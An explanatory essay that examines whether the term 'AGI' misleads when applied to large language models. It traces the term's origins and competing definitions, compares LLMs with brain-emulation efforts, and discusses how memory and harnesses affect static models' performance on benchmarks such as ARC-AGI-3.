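# Does the term AGI mislead when applied to large language models, and what would a capability-based account of general intelligence measure?

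## What AGI has meant and what a large language model is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. People disagree about the exact meaning, and in recent years most of the disagreement has been about one kind of system, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs.

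Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson reports for the university that they don't require a machine to be perfect, since no person is, or to work like a human brain. Others think LLMs are the wrong kind of system to qualify as AGI. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that LLMs approximate intelligent behaviour statistically, and that similar outputs can come from very different processes.

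The two camps disagree about some facts, such as how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations, but much of their dispute is about what "AGI" means. George Musser wrote *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, just after OpenAI had suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. He observed that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

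### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would set off a new arms race, and he used the term for the software that could run it. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human thought.

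Gubrud's original definition used the brain as a yardstick for complexity and speed. He added that engineers might model such systems on the brain but didn't have to, and that the systems didn't need to be conscious. His test was whether they could replace people at jobs like running a mine or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes his practical definition look more like an abstract statement about intelligence than it was.

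The term spread from a different source. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel said he found out about it later in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

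Goertzel avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the people who had built good chess programs. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and Goertzel didn't want to import that debate. He liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the common ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He was less happy with "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others.

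In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained that some researchers adopted the term "AGI" because they felt their colleagues had settled for mastering single tasks after successes like Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative used to sort colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the supposedly narrow work later helped the whole field.

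Goertzel and Pennachin's book defines AGI without reference to the brain, as a system that has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems in varied settings, and can learn to handle kinds of problems that were unknown to it when it was built. Mitchell notes that common definitions later dropped physical tasks, as robots kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That change probably did as much as any technical advance to make a text-based program look like a candidate for AGI.

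OpenAI then supplied the definition that businesses and journalists now quote most. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) covered the charter's release. AGI has since become a contract term. An October 2025 agreement, described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Yet OpenAI doesn't always define the word. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without explaining what AGI is.

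### Four kinds of definition

Current definitions differ in what they count as evidence of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the prominent ones into three groups, based on learning, human cognitive ability and economic usefulness. Definitions based on resemblance to a brain should be included as a fourth group because the critique of the term is aimed at them. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions, lists them separately.

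Morris and colleagues don't think a definition of AGI should require resemblance to a brain. Their example of such a requirement is Gubrud's "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, performs well without learning the way people do, so resemblance to a brain seems unnecessary for the abilities that interest Morris and colleagues. They also point out that most definitions concern what a system can accomplish and leave the mechanism open.

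Some definitions of AGI compare a machine with people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues ask of all such definitions which people the machine has to match, and on which tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues answer the first question with the "well-educated adult", and for the second they borrow from a psychological theory that divides human cognition into ten domains. They adapted tests made for people and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, then a new model, at 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Chen and his co-authors also judge machines by the breadth and depth of their cognitive performance, but they concluded a few months later that LLMs had already reached AGI.

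A machine might also qualify as AGI by its ability to learn new skills, regardless of what it can do at first. In 2015 the roboticist Murray Shanahan, whom Morris and colleagues quote, wrote of an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The well-known definitions by François Chollet, and by Legg with Marcus Hutter, stress adaptability or success across many environments. Whether LLMs qualify in this way depends largely on what counts as learning, because their weights normally stay fixed after training.

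OpenAI defines AGI by economic output, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts often use a similar definition. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it as "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they doubt that it captures all of intelligence, since artistic or emotional ability may have no clear price. They also note that a capable system may produce no economic value if law or custom keeps it out of use.

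Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus regard the economic definition of AGI as a later attempt to weaken a term that stood for flexible, robust competence. Their account fairly describes what Goertzel's circle wanted, but it fits Gubrud less well, since he was writing two decades before the OpenAI charter about machines that could take over industrial and military work.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A program that did most paid desk work better than people do but retained nothing it learned on the job might well meet OpenAI's definition. It would fail Shanahan's if his "learn" means acquiring skills that last. Neither result would depend on whether the program's internal structure resembled a brain.

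### How a large language model works

A neural network in use is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored values called weights, and outputs other numbers. A large model has many billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

Before the network can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. People have no equivalent step. Burnell and colleagues point out that a person takes in writing through another sense, such as sight or touch, while an LLM receives text directly. They link the detail lost in tokenization to the trouble LLMs have had with spelling.

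Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, say "The capital of France is", and the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, so a lower probability means a larger error. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for "Paris" gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error and makes those changes. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens.

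One explanation for why text prediction might lead to general abilities is that doing it well takes more than grammar. A network can better continue a passage of a chemistry textbook if its weights have captured some chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a strong version of this argument to Musser, saying that language is a special task and that mastering it opens the way to an open-ended set of others. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies in the same article that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet first. He says it would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less.

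A network with only this training continues text, which is different from answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses, people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and problems in areas such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. This changes the weights again. Developers then normally stop changing the weights and release the model.

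A question put to the model becomes part of the context, which is the text and other data the model can read when it produces its next output. The context may also hold the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the network again for the next token. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers, and Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly on complex tasks. Many recent models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and this working also goes into the context.

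None of this alters the weights. If a user invents a word and explains it at the start of a conversation, the model can use it correctly ten minutes later because the explanation is still in the context. In a new conversation without that text, the model has no record of the word. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and they think a robust system should also be able to learn and retain new things over time.

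By itself, an LLM only generates output from its context, so it can't open a file or send an email. To make such actions possible, developers write a harness, the software around a model that supplies inputs, tools and memory and carries out the model's actions. If a user asks for a bug in a program to be fixed, the harness puts that request in the context with a list of available tools. The model generates a request for a certain file, and the harness opens the file, copies its contents into the context and runs the model again. The next output might be a correction, which the harness saves before it runs the program's tests and copies the results into the context. An agent is a model working in a loop like this towards a goal. The harness can also provide a kind of memory by saving the model's notes in a file and putting them into the context later.

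This makes it harder to say what a test of an "AI" has tested. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use and developers often don't disclose the parts. They admit it is odd that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### The critique and the question proposed in its place

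Mitchell told Scientific American that the terms people choose "influence how we think about these systems". Critics of the term "AGI" start from a similar idea and say it suggests a brain reproduced in software. A large language model is instead a calculation whose weights developers have fitted to text and then fixed.

They would instead ask the narrower question of how closely a trained model with fixed weights can match what human thinking produces on tasks people need done. To answer it, researchers would compare the model's work with people's work on those tasks, and could leave open whether anything inside the model resembles a brain.

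## Does the term imply a brain built in software?

Critics who say the term AGI implies a brain built in software argue the point in different ways, and no single text is the standard version. Their argument starts from the observation that brains produce the only known general intelligence. Calling a machine AGI therefore implies that it reproduces what goes on inside a brain. LLMs don't do that, so critics conclude that the term misleads when applied to them.

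The claim about LLMs is well supported. The premise that "AGI" implies a brain built in software is weaker, because a term for an ability need not describe how the ability comes about.

### From the only example to the meaning of the word

Part of the dispute is whether brains are still the only example of general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, count LLMs as a second example. A critic who starts from the premise that only brains have general intelligence is assuming that they are wrong.

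Even if we accept the premise, it doesn't support a claim about mechanism. Before aeroplanes, the familiar flyers were birds, bats and insects, which all flap their wings, but "flight" never meant flapping. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* uses aeroplanes to make the same point about LLMs, which can finish a sentence as a person would while processing information differently. Similarly, "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, but few people now think that a laptop works like a human brain.

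The critic can reply that anyone can see an aeroplane has no feathers, whereas a chatbot's user sees only fluent text and can't look inside. The name might therefore lead the user to imagine something brain-like in there. This is a reasonable worry, but it concerns what people infer from the word, which we would need surveys and experiments, rather than definitions, to find out.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

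"Reproducing a brain" could mean copying only its results or also copying the process behind them. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) draws this distinction by treating a piece of behaviour as a function *f*, which assigns an output to each input. One agent simulates another's *f*-behaviour if it also computes *f*, by any method. It emulates that behaviour if it computes *f* in the same way as the other agent, for example with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures.

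Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, treats simulation and emulation as the ends of a spectrum. The simulation end requires only functional equivalence, meaning the same outputs for the same inputs. The closer a system is to emulation, the more of the steps in between must also match.

Two sorting programs can be functionally equivalent without either emulating the other. Suppose both receive the list 5, 2, 4, 1. The first finds the smallest number, puts it at the front, and repeats this with the rest. The second splits the list into 5, 2 and 4, 1, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two leading numbers. Both return 1, 2, 4, 5, and they will agree on every other list of numbers too.

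The difference in method can still matter. To sort a thousand numbers, the first program makes 499,500 comparisons and the second fewer than 9,000. Someone could not tell the programs apart from the sorted lists alone, but might be able to by timing them.

How much has to match also depends on the level of description. Two computers with different chips that run the merging program carry out the same algorithmic steps, but electric charge moves differently in each. Rapaport concedes that his terms are still vague, and he leaves open what to say about different sorting algorithms, which can sort the same list through very different steps.

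*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) includes the level of detail in its definition of a brain emulation. Following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), the report defines an emulation as a model that matches the brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A simulation only needs to match the outputs.

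Their example of a simulation is an LLM trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning also applies to an LLM trained on the writing of millions of people. That model has far more data, but the data is still mostly a record of what people wrote.

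Strictly speaking, an LLM isn't functionally equivalent to a person either, because different people answer the same question differently and LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness. Rapaport suggests a looser standard, in which a machine only has to get within the range of human ability, because there is no "generic brain" for it to match.

### An argument that AGI would need a brain in software

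One well-developed argument ties AGI to a brain in software. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, claim that the only way to engineer AGI is to create "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do.

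The rest of the argument is mathematical. To emulate a system, engineers would need a model that predicts its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can build such a model for a complex system such as the human neurocognitive system. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and that the same obstacle rules out machines with even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no predictive model will fit the measurements scientists take from such a system. Fluid turbulence is one of their simpler examples.

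None of this shows that the word "AGI" misleads. Their definition is about performance and doesn't mention the brain. They introduce emulation later, as a claim about engineering, and devote part of the book to rejecting other routes. If "AGI" meant a brain in software, there would be no other routes to reject. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible too, but whose name describes well enough what it would be. If they are right, calling an LLM "AGI" is a false claim, like calling a battery a perpetual motion machine, but the term itself is not at fault.

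Rapaport rejects the premise that AI requires emulating the brain. He sees AI research as the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and copying the brain as at most one way to find out. He compares the argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough. Even if no ladder is long enough, a rocket can get there.

Rapaport also questions the claim that AGI is impossible. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible in this strong sense, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only evidence that existing mathematical methods fall short. He points out that Newton's predecessors could have argued in much the same way that physics was beyond them.

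People act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because nobody could act on everything at once. He asks why a machine should need a more complete one. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to be provably safe to be worth having if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this and argue in the book that even an approximation must fail, because its results will drift away from reality exponentially. But errors in weather forecasts also grow exponentially, and forecasts for the next few days are still useful because meteorologists keep adding new observations. Simon (2023), another critic of the book, mentions the NASA missions DART, which knocked an asteroid off course, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from another. They give him the impression that people who want accurate enough approximations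 tend to find them.

Simon also notes that Landgrebe and Smith have a second argument for their conclusion, which starts from the fact that people cope with the complex systems around them. Because this argument concerns what a machine would have to handle rather than how it would have to be built, refuting the emulation premise doesn't refute it.

LLMs have nonetheless undermined the premise. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith call it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data for a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. LLMs now converse on almost any subject. Rapaport didn't think that ChatGPT understood anything, but he conceded in 2023 that it arguably already did what the passage ruled out. Its developers didn't build it by modelling a brain. This shows that an ability Landgrebe and Smith considered central to AGI can be developed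 to a high level without brain emulation, though it doesn't show that LLMs have general intelligence.

Routledge, the publisher, describes Landgrebe and Smith's revised and expanded second edition (2025) as making the same core argument for the same two reasons: intelligence is a capability of a complex system, and nobody can model such systems in a way that would let them run on a computer. The main visible changes are a new chapter on the status of physics and a reworked chapter on transhumanism that now covers simulation and uploading.

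### What a brain in software would look like

Some scientists are trying to build brains in software, and their work makes a useful comparison. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the field's founding plan when the idea was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues, reviewing progress since then, divide the work into three parts: recording the activity of neurons in a living animal, mapping the structure of the brain after death, and using both sets of data to build a model that runs on a computer.

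The mapping is slow. Technicians harden the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through thousands of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points. The cost per neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

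In 2024 researchers completed a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, or synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned it into a working model the same year. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, separates what they measured from what they assumed. The wiring and the number of contacts between neurons came from the fly. A program predicted from images of the brain which chemical each synapse uses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge, fires at a threshold and resets. All the model neurons have the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for each cell.

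When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as happens when a real fly touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between should be involved. The researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies, and only some were correct.

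That check on the steps in between makes this an attempt at emulation. Much of the publicity omitted it in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon's model covers over 125,000 neurons and builds on Shiu's, and that the company wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but days later its technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, objected that watching the virtual fly behave can't show how good the emulation is. Judging that requires looking inside the model for patterns known from real flies, such as the rhythms of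 the circuits that drive movement.

A later, larger map covers about 166,700 neurons in a male fly and includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault adds that a connectome leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu's team had estimated the strength of synapses by multiplying every contact count by a single constant, found by trial and error.

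Researchers have imaged very little of the human brain in enough detail to see synapses. The largest piece is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. They identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and have fully checked 104 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. Asimov Press calls it the closest thing yet to a true human brain model, but also "basic", because the wiring was mostly guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show a single cell.

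### How LLMs compare with brains

An LLM's weights come from training on text, not from measurements of a brain, which is probably its deepest difference from even a crude fly model. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on a scale whose "pure simulation" end has artificial connections, one type of neuron, no chemical signalling, fixed parameters and no real concept of time. They give ordinary artificial neural networks as examples of several of these features. An LLM belongs at or near that end of the scale.

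The training data differ as well. A thirteen-year-old has probably heard and read fewer than 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens, over ten thousand times as many. The child also sees, touches and moves things, and can ask questions.

Energy use is harder to compare fairly. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 360 times as much. But millions of people can use a trained model, which isn't true of a brain.

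People also keep learning as they go, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed in use. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* mentioned Ben Goertzel's test of this ability, which is whether you could put the system through college, and said that LLMs could not pass it.

There are also some similarities that look striking. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listened to language, and gave the same material to 43 language models. They tested how well each model's internal activity predicted the brain activity. The best models predicted nearly all of the variation that was predictable given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

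Later work makes this result look weaker. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed three of the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Earlier studies had often split the recordings at random, so a model could be tested on a moment just after one it had been fitted to. With random splits, a feature that tracked only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the LLMs did. In one dataset, sentence length, a sentence's position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the trained models had predicted. Some overlap remained, but much less than the headline figure.

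Even a robust match wouldn't show that an LLM works the way a brain does. According to Scientific American, researchers can train one network on English and another on French, then line up their internal maps of word associations. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai explains that the maps have the same shape because both languages refer to the same world. Brains and LLMs might likewise form similar representations because they process the same language, even if they process it differently.

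The match also concerns only part of the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, one of Schrimpf's co-authors, told Scientific American that LLMs are "language processors" and that nobody should expect them to think. She compared the brain to a Swiss Army knife and an LLM to a really great corkscrew. Current models can do more than that comparison suggests, since they also handle images, write programs and use tools, but this wider range of abilities doesn't make their internal workings more like a brain's.

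Some AI researchers deliberately borrow from neuroscience. Goertzel and others have built systems around global workspace theory, which holds that specialised parts of the brain compete to make information available to all the others. Kanai and his colleagues found the hallmarks of such a workspace in Perceiver, a Google DeepMind model whose designers hadn't set out to build one. These systems resemble the brain in overall organisation, but that doesn't make them emulations of it.

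### What the word means and what people hear

Most definitions of AGI leave the mechanism open, and even Gubrud didn't ask engineers to copy a brain. Rapaport takes it as obvious that AGI researchers want a functional equivalent of a brain, not a recreated one. So the term doesn't *mean* a brain in software, and calling an LLM AGI isn't the same as saying it is one.

A casual reader could still easily conclude that AGI is a kind of artificial brain. Scientific American defines AGI by its abilities, as "a system with humanlike adaptability and creativity", but the same article has a subtitle about designing machines "to think like humans" and a picture with a brain at its centre. The article does go on to explain how little of the brain LLMs resemble.

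Anna Bavaresco's *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) argues that describing AI models as "brain-inspired" or "thinking" does harm. "Brain-inspired" could refer to several brain regions and levels of description, and she thinks this vagueness helps companies and researchers present their work more appealingly. She adds that words like "thinking" may lead people to trust a model's advice on sensitive matters, fear that it will become sentient or grow attached to it. These claims are plausible, but Bavaresco offers no data on how readers react, and "AGI" isn't among the terms she criticises.

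There is experimental evidence that the names given to AI systems affect how people see them. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, reported in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues varied the term used for systems that make or support decisions and asked laypeople for their impressions. The term affected perceptions of a system, such as how complex it seemed, and judgements about it, such as how far people trusted it.

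That makes it more likely that "AGI" shapes what people expect, but it doesn't show that they expect a brain. Langer and colleagues didn't test "AGI" or ask whether participants pictured a brain in software. No published experiment seems to do both.

Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same description of an LLM, label it "AGI", "AI" or "a broadly capable AI system" for different participants, and ask how they think it works inside. The comparison between "AGI" and "AI" matters most, because "artificial intelligence" already borrows a word that people mainly use for living things, and "neural network" refers to the brain. If participants pictured a brain as often when the label was "AI", dropping "general" wouldn't correct them.

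## What it means to call a model static

A static model is a trained model with fixed weights. The question that critics would ask instead of "Is it AGI?" is about a model of this kind. A system that runs on a static model can get better at a job without any change to the model's weights, even though "static" can sound like "unable to learn". How much better it gets depends largely on what the system keeps from one step to the next.

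### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

A bare model computes

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

where *x* is the context, *w* is the weights and *y* is the output (or, strictly, the probabilities behind it). Calling the model static means that *w* doesn't change while people use it. Given the same context on Monday and on Friday, each possible answer is just as likely on both days, whatever the model processed in between.

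Most products add some memory. At step *t*, the system takes a new input and the memory left from the previous step, and produces an output and an updated memory:

(*y*ₜ, *m*ₜ) = *F*(*x*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁; *w*)

Here *F* covers the harness as well as the model. The weights have no subscript because they are the same at every step. The memory changes, so the same question can get a different answer later.

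*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls a system stateless if it responds only to the current problem, and stateful if its response also depends on earlier problems and how they went. A system can therefore be both static and stateful. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an AI system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with cryptic table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it makes fewer. A stateless system has to rediscover the price units every time, while a stateful one can record them once. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system recorded becomes wrong.

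A strong model might score well on such a task without learning from earlier questions, so Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its history and subtract the second score from the first. They divide the average difference by the largest gain possible. If a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, gained 25.4% across six tasks. They tested models from spring 2026 and earlier, so current ones may well do better.

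### Where a system can keep what it learns

| Place | What it can hold | What the system loses, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Text and other data in full, up to a size limit | The oldest material if the harness cuts it to make room, and everything when a new conversation starts |
| The model's notes | Whatever the model writes down for later | Whatever it left out, once the original is no longer in the context |
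| Retained reasoning | The working behind earlier outputs, such as plans and rejected ideas | All of it after each step, if the harness discards it |
| Compaction | A summary of a long history | Details missing from the summary, each time the system compacts |
| External files | Almost any amount, across many conversations | Nothing until someone deletes the files, but a file has no effect until the system reads it |
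| Retraining | Patterns from far more data than fits in a context | Some earlier abilities, if new training overwrites them |

Only retraining changes *w*. Everything else in the table changes what is in the model's context when it produces the next output.

More elaborate memory isn't necessarily better. Asawa and colleagues compared keeping the full history with several systems designed to manage memory. Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, about matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4 (20.2% against 20.1%). ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and was the most expensive system in the test. Some systems also retained early conclusions even after feedback had shown that these were wrong.

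Notes have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models repeatedly play an obscure board game and take notes between attempts. An outside audit in July 2026 found that the models left contradictions in their notes and often recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

External files can hold skills as well as facts. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent retrieves a written skill that suits the task, uses it, and then revises it based on the result, while the weights stay frozen. Deciding when a skill applies is difficult. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for repairing one type of bug and saves it in a shared memory. The rule can then end up in prompts about unrelated bugs.

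Retraining can cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads what it has learned across its weights, so changing them to fit new material can damage older abilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons and the neocortex changes more gradually.

### Learning unfamiliar games

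ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 small video games that test how well people and AI systems learn something new. It provides unusually clear evidence of how much memory can change what a fixed set of weights achieves. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player had to work out earlier.

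The score measures how many actions a system takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Reasoning between actions isn't counted, so a system can think for as long as its budget allows.

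The foundation tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person saw a given game only once. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed a level.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each game, usually out of ten or so who tried. All ten players solved one of the public games, but only two of 14 solved another. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is a harder standard than the typical person's performance.

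When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one failure. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game in 37 actions, even though its theory of what clicking did was wrong. It applied the same theory to the second level, which required the correct one, and never recovered.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores that July had a different cause. The model got 7.8% on the games the foundation reserves for testing commercial models, and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters,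 the harness also cut off the oldest part.

OpenAI's researchers ran the same model on the public games, but retained its reasoning and used compaction instead of cutting. It scored 38.3%, almost three times its previous score, with about a sixth of the output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways itself. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the hidden games:

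| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
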